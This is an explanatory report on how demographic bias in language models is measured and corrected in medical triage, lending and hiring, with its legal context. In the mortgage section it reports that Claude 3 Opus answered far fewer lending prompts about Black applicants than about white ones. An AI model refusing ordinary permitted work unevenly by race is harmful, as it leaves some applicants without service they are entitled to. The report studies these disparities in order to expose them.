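The training data also differed. Taraghi's models learned from general conversation or code, which had little to do with the test questions about stereotypes. Adappanavar's models learned the same task they were tested on, using data from patients at the same hospital. The training split contained all 13 versions of each case. If the models learned from all 13, each with the same correct answer, the data would have taught them to ignore the labels, which is itself a fairness intervention.

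A model that scores well on full patient records may score poorly when it has less information. When the researchers gave the original models only the patient's age and main complaint, every mFARM score fell to 0.331 or below, and Qwen's triage score fell from 0.690 to 0. Testing on complete records is therefore the wrong test for a model that a hospital plans to use at the front desk.

The precision at which a hospital stores a model's parameters can change the score. Storing them at 8 bits instead of 16, a common way to save memory, raised all eight scores. At 4 bits, six scores were higher than at 16 bits and two were lower. Adappanavar and colleagues suggest that rounding disrupts learned stereotypes. Another possibility is that it blurs the tiny but consistent differences to which mFARM is very sensitive.

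### Counterfactual studies of clinical advice

The most widely cited test of clinical advice is a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from their hospital system, Mount Sinai, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

Given the same clinical details, models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. A ratio of six could mean a rise from 1% to 6% or from 10% to 60%, so it doesn't show how many patients such advice would affect.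 Models also recommended advanced imaging, such as CT scans, significantly more often for patients with high incomes.

The study found no support in clinical guidelines for these differences, and income is not a medical reason to withhold a scan. Some of the differences might still be defensible. For example, a doctor may keep a homeless patient in hospital when a patient with housing could safely rest at home.

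Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 labels. Its decisions varied with the labels at least as much as those of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and it seemed worse on several measures. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

The direction of the bias also depends on the complaint. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports that models recommended mental health interventions more often for transgender and low-income patients with digestive complaints. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) found fewer mental health referrals for some marginalised groups in a test on 100 invented cases of dizziness, reported in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*. A hospital that corrected for too many referrals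 in one department could therefore make the bias worse in another.

Young and Matthews found much less bias in their pain study, using data collected in November 2026. They tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on six emergency or post-operative cases and 50 cases written by clinicians. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stated or implied by a name, and compared each patient with a white man who had the same condition. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinicians' cases, every difference in the models' pain ratings was equivalent to zero within about a quarter of a point on a 10-point scale.

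The results for opioids are less certain. On the clinicians' cases, the data could not rule out gaps of up to about 16 percentage points in how often the models offered an opioid. The expert's answer in all 50 cases was to offer one, and 9 of the 17 configurations tested on them did so for at least 95% of the white men, so these configurations could hardly offer opioids more often to the other groups, though they could offer them much less often. A more lenient correction, applied within each configuration, left six significant differences, all favouring Black patients.

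The choice of model affected the responses far more than the patient's identity did. The white male patient received a high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration. A hospital that replaced one model with another could change every patient's treatment while the gaps between groups stayed near zero.

Differences in labels and outcomes may explain much of the contrast with Omar's study. The pain study varied only race and sex, whereas Omar's labels also covered housing, income and sexual orientation. Young and Matthews cite another triage study in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race did not. The pain study also used a single prompt for each set of cases, so its results may not hold for other prompts.

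### Separating bias from noise

In the triage study, the two versions of each case differed only in name, sex and age, so hiding those details should have made them identical. But DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave different ratings in 11.9% of pairs with the details hidden, compared with 12.0% with them included. For Mistral-Small-3.2, the figures were 13.5% and 12.7%. Most of these two models' differences in ratings are therefore probably random variation. Young and Matthews measured this variation directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, which changed its answer to a repeated prompt 0.4% of the time.

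The fairness instruction that raised Mistral's flip rate to 34.3% may have made the model less consistent overall rather than more sensitive to sex. Either effect would be a reason not to use the instruction, but only greater sensitivity to sex would be a fairness failure.

The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias, because random changes should go both ways equally often. DeepSeek gave the less urgent rating to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man. With the demographic details hidden from the prompt, the ratio was 1.00.

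The imbalance was much larger for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in only 10. Gemini's ratio was 4.83 to 1. Bias could be most dangerous for these patients, and doctors have tended to investigate and treat heart attacks less aggressively in women. A single flip rate for all complaints would not have shown this imbalance.

The choice of names also adds noise. In one part of the pain study, Gemma 3 12B rated patients from other groups slightly higher than white men. Almost all of the difference came from comparisons in which the white man was named Greg Baker, and it nearly disappeared when he was named Todd Walsh.

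### Corrections that move between hospitals

Both mFARM and the triage study used patients from the same Boston hospital, so neither shows whether a fairness correction would work elsewhere. The best evidence on that comes from medical imaging. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one dataset and tested them on others. These models classify images, so the study can only suggest what might happen with a language model.

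They chose their fairness metric according to the harm, comparing across groups how often the model missed a disease such as an enlarged heart or, for the label "no finding", how often it classified a sick patient as healthy. Ordinary training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Methods that gave more weight to neglected groups, or that removed demographic information from the model's internal representation, could close such gaps on the original data with little loss of overall performance. But some other measures got worse, including how well the predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies in each group.

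The researchers then checked whether the models that were fairest on the original data were also the fairest on the new data, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation between fairness on the original and new data was 0.98, so fairness carried over almost perfectly. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new data. The correlation was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three others. Accuracy carried over well in all 16.

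In one example, a model trained on a Californian dataset wrongly classified sick women and men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal representations contained less demographic information were often the fairest on new data. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, instead added synthetic images to training sets of chest X-rays, tissue samples and photographs of skin. This improved diagnosis for underrepresented groups, especially on data that differed from the training set. Fairness improvements can therefore transfer to new data, at least for images.

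In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Yang's co-author Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients, and to train their own models when they have enough data. The same advice makes sense for language models, especially because staff at another hospital may write their notes differently.

### What invented cases leave out

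Written cases omit much of what a triage nurse uses. As Young and Matthews point out, a nurse sees how ill a patient looks, how hard they are breathing and whether they can walk, and hears from relatives or the ambulance crew. Bias could enter through any of these. If staff wrote shorter notes about some groups, a counterfactual test would not detect the effect either, because it changes only the label.

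A detail in the case can also hide bias. In a pilot for the pain study, the researchers included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated it every time. This would have made those two models look perfectly fair, so the researchers removed the rating from the main tests.

These studies also measure only the model's answers. They can't show whether a doctor would follow the advice, correct its bias or add to it, or what would happen to the patient.

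Evidence from real use is scarce, and no published study appears to compare how different groups of patients fared before and after a hospital adopted a language model. The best-known evidence of harm comes from an older kind of algorithm, which health systems used to assess the needs of millions of patients. It used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Swapping patients' names would not have revealed this, because the error came from predicting cost instead of illness.

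*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) has the advantage of testing a product that the public was already using. The researchers gave OpenAI's health service 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. Race and gender had no significant effect, although the data could not exclude clinically important differences. But the service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, so treating groups equally would not be enough to make it safe.

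### Legal duties

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applied this ban explicitly to tools that support decisions about patient care, including AI. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They also had to make reasonable efforts to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. The rule did not ban these inputs, so tools could still account for clinically relevant differences between patients. A language model that reads a patient's full record will usually receive several of these inputs.

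The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need outside certification. It requires providers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. These duties were originally due to apply to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so a hospital needs to check which dates now apply to its system.

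Neither law sets a numerical limit for EOD or any other fairness metric.

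## Studies of lending and hiring decisions

Counterfactual tests are easier to interpret in lending and hiring than in medicine. A doctor sometimes needs to know a patient's sex, but a lender or employer almost never has a lawful reason to consider an applicant's sex or race, so a decision that changes with the applicant's name is nearly always a fault. However, the tests have produced conflicting results about which groups language models favour.

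### Loan records as text

The text format of an applicant's record can affect both the accuracy and the fairness of a language model's lending decisions. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models loan records from Ghana (614 applicants), Germany (1,000) and the United States (1,451). They wrote each record in several formats. JSON lists field names and values in curly brackets, GReaT produces phrases such as "age is 32, sex is female", and LIFT produces a full sentence about a 32-year-old woman applying for a loan.

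GReaT and LIFT tended to give better predictions but wider gaps between women and men. LIFT makes the applicant's sex part of the subject of the sentence, which may give it more weight, though the study did not test this. No format was best for every model and country. A bank that has tested a fairness intervention with one format should therefore test it again with any new one, even if the model and the records stay the same.

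Azime and colleagues included up to eight solved examples in the prompt, balanced between men and women. The examples improved predictive performance by 5% to 60%, but their effect on fairness was mixed. With eight examples, equal opportunity difference (EOD) still exceeded 0.10 for some formats on the Ghanaian data.

The study also included FinMA-7B, whose developers had fine-tuned two versions for financial tasks. The table shows the gaps between women and men for prompts that used the JSON format and included no examples.

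| Model or rule | SPD, Germany | EOD, Germany | EOD, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answer at random | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| FinMA-7B-full | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| FinMA-7B-NLP | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 27B (instruction-tuned) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Azime and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on financial data may amplify historical gender bias, but their comparison of FinMA with Llama 3 can't establish this, because the two models differ in their original training as well as in financial tuning. FinMA is based on the first LLaMA model, from 2023. To isolate the effect of the tuning, researchers would have to compare FinMA with that model.

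Llama 3's zeros are also poor evidence of fairness, because Azime and colleagues found that language models often gave every applicant the same answer. On the German test set of 200 people, random guessing, which doesn't depend on sex, produced larger gaps than FinMA. Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, had the largest gap of the language models on the US data.

### Mortgage applications with the race stated

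In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining a stated race (Black or white) with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Because the researchers also varied credit scores, they could convert this gap into score points. An increase of one standard deviation, or 61 points, raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so the gap was equivalent to

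8.5 / 4.3 × 61 ≈ 120 points

The average for approvals across eight models was about 52 points. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, with GPT-4 Turbo's 0.35 percentage points higher. Gaps were larger for riskier loans. For an applicant with a credit score of about 654, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was 13 points, and the higher rate would have added about $35,700 in interest for a Black borrower over 30 years on an average loan.

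Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, another disparity that approval rates would not show. A lender that sent unanswered cases to a slower manual process would treat the groups differently before making any decision.

Bowen and colleagues then added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared, and its interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

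These are large improvements from one sentence, but the prompt stated the applicant's race on a line of its own, which a lender could delete. Names and addresses are harder to remove. When the prompt signalled race by name instead, approvals were 1.3 points lower and interest rates 0.10 points higher for names that people perceive as Black. Applicants from the city with the largest Black population share in each state got rates 0.06 points higher than those from the city with the smallest. The researchers tested the instruction only on prompts that stated race, so it may not work on these weaker signals.

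In slides from January 2026, Bowen and colleagues compared the model's recommendations with the repayment records of 1,000 approved loans. When the prompt included the borrower's race, the model recommended rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers, after adjustment for credit score, debt and loan size. The difference was 0.06 points and not significant when race was left out. They also found no significant racial difference in late payment, but they could easily have missed a real one, because only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind and the margin of error was about 8 percentage points.

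### Neighbourhoods and reasons for denial

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such instructions also work on indirect signals. The researchers took 8,373 applications that lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They presented each application twice, once with its real neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt gave the minority share of the neighbourhood's population but not the applicant's race.

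The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model denied the version from the minority neighbourhood, averaged over five states and three groups. One instruction was to ignore neighbourhood characteristics, and another was to act as a fair-lending examiner.

| Model | No instruction | Ignore neighbourhood | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
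| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

No instruction narrowed the gap in all four models. A reminder of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against credit discrimination, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points, although a similar instruction had narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's gap in Bowen's study. The two studies differed in models, signal and wording, so the reason for the conflicting results is unclear. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt layout that most of the models had not seen in training, which may have made the instructions less effective.

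This study offers a better test of financial tuning than the one with FinMA, because Llama-Open-Finance-8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which the study also tested. The tuned model had a smaller gap in decisions than Llama 3.1. But it cited insufficient cash more often for minority neighbourhoods, which Llama 3.1 did not. Among New York applications that the tuned model denied in both the Hispanic-neighbourhood and white-neighbourhood versions, it gave this reason for 35% of the Hispanic versions and 18% of the white ones. Financial tuning may have narrowed one disparity and created another, though a single pair of models can't establish a general effect.

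Mistral's reasons for denial also differed between the minority and white versions of applications, despite its near-zero gap. When it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason for 51% of the minority versions and 8% of the white ones. US rules require lenders to give specific reasons for a denial, and an applicant can't correct or dispute "other". With the reminder of credit law, 35 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group showed significant disparities in the use of "other", up from 20.

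The gaps may be larger than a lender would see in practice. Underwriters also see applicants' credit scores and savings, and a model with little financial information may rely more on the neighbourhood. The sample also contained only applications that lenders had turned down, and Bowen's results suggest that disparities are largest for weak applications.

### Résumé audits

Economists have long tested employers by sending them identical applications under different names. In the largest recent US experiment, with about 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered employers' reply rate by about 2 percentage points. Researchers have since repeated such tests on language models at a much larger scale.

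| Audit | What the model produced | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | A ranking of résumés | White names favoured in 85% of tests | Female names favoured in 11% of tests |
| An and colleagues | A score for each résumé | Lower scores for Black men | Higher scores for women |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2023 model | Yes or no to an interview | 2.1 points in favour of white names | 1.9 points in favour of men |
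| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, later models | Yes or no to an interview | No gap, or up to 3.0 points in favour of Black names | No gap, or up to 5.8 points in favour of women |
| Keita and colleagues | An estimated salary | Inconsistent across models | 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used embedding models, which turn texts into vectors and rank résumés by similarity to a job description. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, the study included about 550 real résumés, and the models never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

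In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o score about 361,000 résumés. They estimate that the score differences could change an applicant's chance of passing a cut-off by about 1 to 3 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, its only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favoured white or male candidates. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

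In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated each candidate's salary, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. All five gave men higher average estimates in both roles.

### Why the gaps change direction

The age of the model can't fully explain the different results, although it is the most obvious explanation. An and colleagues found that the models they tested, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured women, whereas *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men. The two audits may have used different versions of that model, but one also asked for a score and the other for a yes or no.

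The measured gap also depends on whether the model has to choose between candidates. Suppose two résumés differ only in the name, and a model scores them 7.01 and 7.00. If every résumé with a score of 6 or more gets an interview, both candidates get one and there is no gap. If the model has to pick one, the first candidate wins every time. A ranking can therefore turn a tiny preference into a complete one, so Wilson and Caliskan's 85% measures how often white names came out ahead, not how large their advantage was. It can't be compared directly with the 2 or 3 points in a yes-or-no audit, which measure the difference in how often each group gets a yes.

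The signals of identity also differ. Keita and colleagues varied names and pronouns, but they also added words such as "decisive" to male versions of a résumé and "empathetic" to female versions. In a follow-up on 300 résumés, they tested this wording separately from the names, titles and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The names, titles and pronouns had a significant effect in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Removing names would therefore leave much of the difference.

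The wording of the job advertisement can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that advertisements with assertive, achievement-oriented language lowered female candidates' scores. Language about cooperation partly reversed this effect. Details about the employer had a similar influence in Karvonen and Marks's tests. An employer that tests a screening tool on one kind of vacancy can't assume the result holds for others.

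The same model can favour different groups in different domains. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black names of all 14 models, at 3.0 points. In Agarwal's mortgage audit, it denied applications from minority neighbourhoods 12 points more often. The hiring study used names and the mortgage audit used neighbourhoods, so the difference may not be due to the domain alone. But a correction meant to remove the hiring preference could widen the lending gap if it made the model less favourable to Black applicants everywhere.

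### Audits of systems in use

Audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 provide some of the little public data on hiring software in real use. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on automated tools to screen candidates in the city have had to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability, and sets no minimum ratio.

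Few employers publish these audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so the others had not necessarily broken it. This discretion also makes the published ratios a poor guide to hiring tools in general, since an employer with bad results has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. Vendors can also pool data from several employers, so the ratio an employer publishes may not describe its own applicants.

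Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

In the leading court case, *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, job applicants allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Many large employers use Workday's software to manage applications. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law and the federal disability law to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One claim is that the software penalises signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations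 and argues that its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to reject the nationwide classes the plaintiffs proposed for their other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company argues that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data did not include it. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

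The case shows the limits of both kinds of test. If Workday's software ignores names, swapping them will not change its output, even if the software rejects people with gaps in their employment, which disabled people have more often. An outcome audit would detect the lower selection rate, but only with data on who is disabled. A counterfactual test for age discrimination would not need the missing age data, because testers could change the graduation year on a résumé and compare the scores. They would need access to the software, though, and the test would not show whether recruiters followed the scores.

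An outcome audit also can't distinguish discrimination from a difference in qualifications. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports that US government underwriting software approves minority applicants less often even though it isn't given their race. Differences in credit scores, debt and other risk factors explain most of the racial gap in lenders' denials, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. A counterfactual test of such software would find no bias, while a comparison of approval rates might suggest a large one.

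Outcome audits also miss changes in individual decisions that cancel out. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, swapping the names changed Llama 3.1 8B's decision in 15% of pairs, but the overall gap was only 3 points.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rough test of whether a hiring process disadvantages a group. The rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 60 of 200 men (30%) and 33 of 150 women (22%) get an interview. The ratio is 0.22/0.30 = 0.73, so the process fails. If three more women got interviews, the ratio would be exactly 0.80 and the process would pass.

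The rule does not account for sample size. If an employer interviews 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.60, but a gap like that often arises by chance. If it interviews 30,000 of 100,000 men and 27,000 of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance.

High approval rates make the four-fifths rule very lenient. GPT-4 Turbo approved about 91% of the loans in Bowen's main experiment, so a gap of 8.5 points implies approval rates of roughly 95% for white applicants and 87% for Black applicants. The ratio of 0.91 passes easily, even though the disparity is equivalent to 120 credit-score points and the model rejected Black applicants almost three times as often as white applicants. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama 3.1 8B's approval rates of 45% and 66% give a ratio of 0.69, which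 fails. The rule was designed for employment, so a lender would be using it only as an informal benchmark.

A failing ratio also does not prove illegality. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification). An employer can defend a rule that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less impact.

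### When a correction breaks the law

An intervention that reduces disparate impact can be disparate treatment. Suppose an employer's model scores candidates from 0 to 1, and the employer closes a gap by interviewing men who score at least 0.6 and women who score at least 0.5. A woman who scores 0.55 then gets an interview and a man with the same score doesn't, solely because of sex. Since 1991, US employment law has explicitly banned adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex in employment-related tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex.

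This is a serious obstacle for reject-option classification and for Asiaee and Aryan's group-specific thresholds, which both use group membership to make decisions. Correlation tuning uses it only to edit the training data, and the finished model applies one rule to everyone. Karvonen and Marks's edit also applies the same operation to every applicant. These two methods carry less obvious legal risk, but courts have given little guidance on them.

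Using race or sex to design a fairer process can also carry legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact before it discards results for this reason. A safer approach is to look for a model that predicts equally well with smaller gaps between groups before using any model to make decisions.

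Lenders may also lack the data they need to measure the gaps. US rules require them to collect race and sex for most mortgages but generally forbid them to ask about either for other loans. To calculate EOD, a credit card issuer may therefore have to estimate group membership from names and addresses, which adds error.

### Federal, state and European rules

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The federal employment regulator then moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases, and in November 2025 the consumer finance regulator proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so employment law still expressly provides for such claims, and private plaintiffs can still bring them, as in the Workday case.

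Several states, by contrast, have adopted rules against discrimination by AI. California has applied its employment discrimination rules explicitly to automated decision systems since October 2025, and requires employers to keep related records for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut's law, in force since October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed its start until at least June 2026.

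The European Union's AI Act classifies software for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, like emergency triage systems, so the same duties to examine data for bias apply. The European Commission has proposed delaying these duties until as late as December 2027. The Act also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include deleting the data afterwards.
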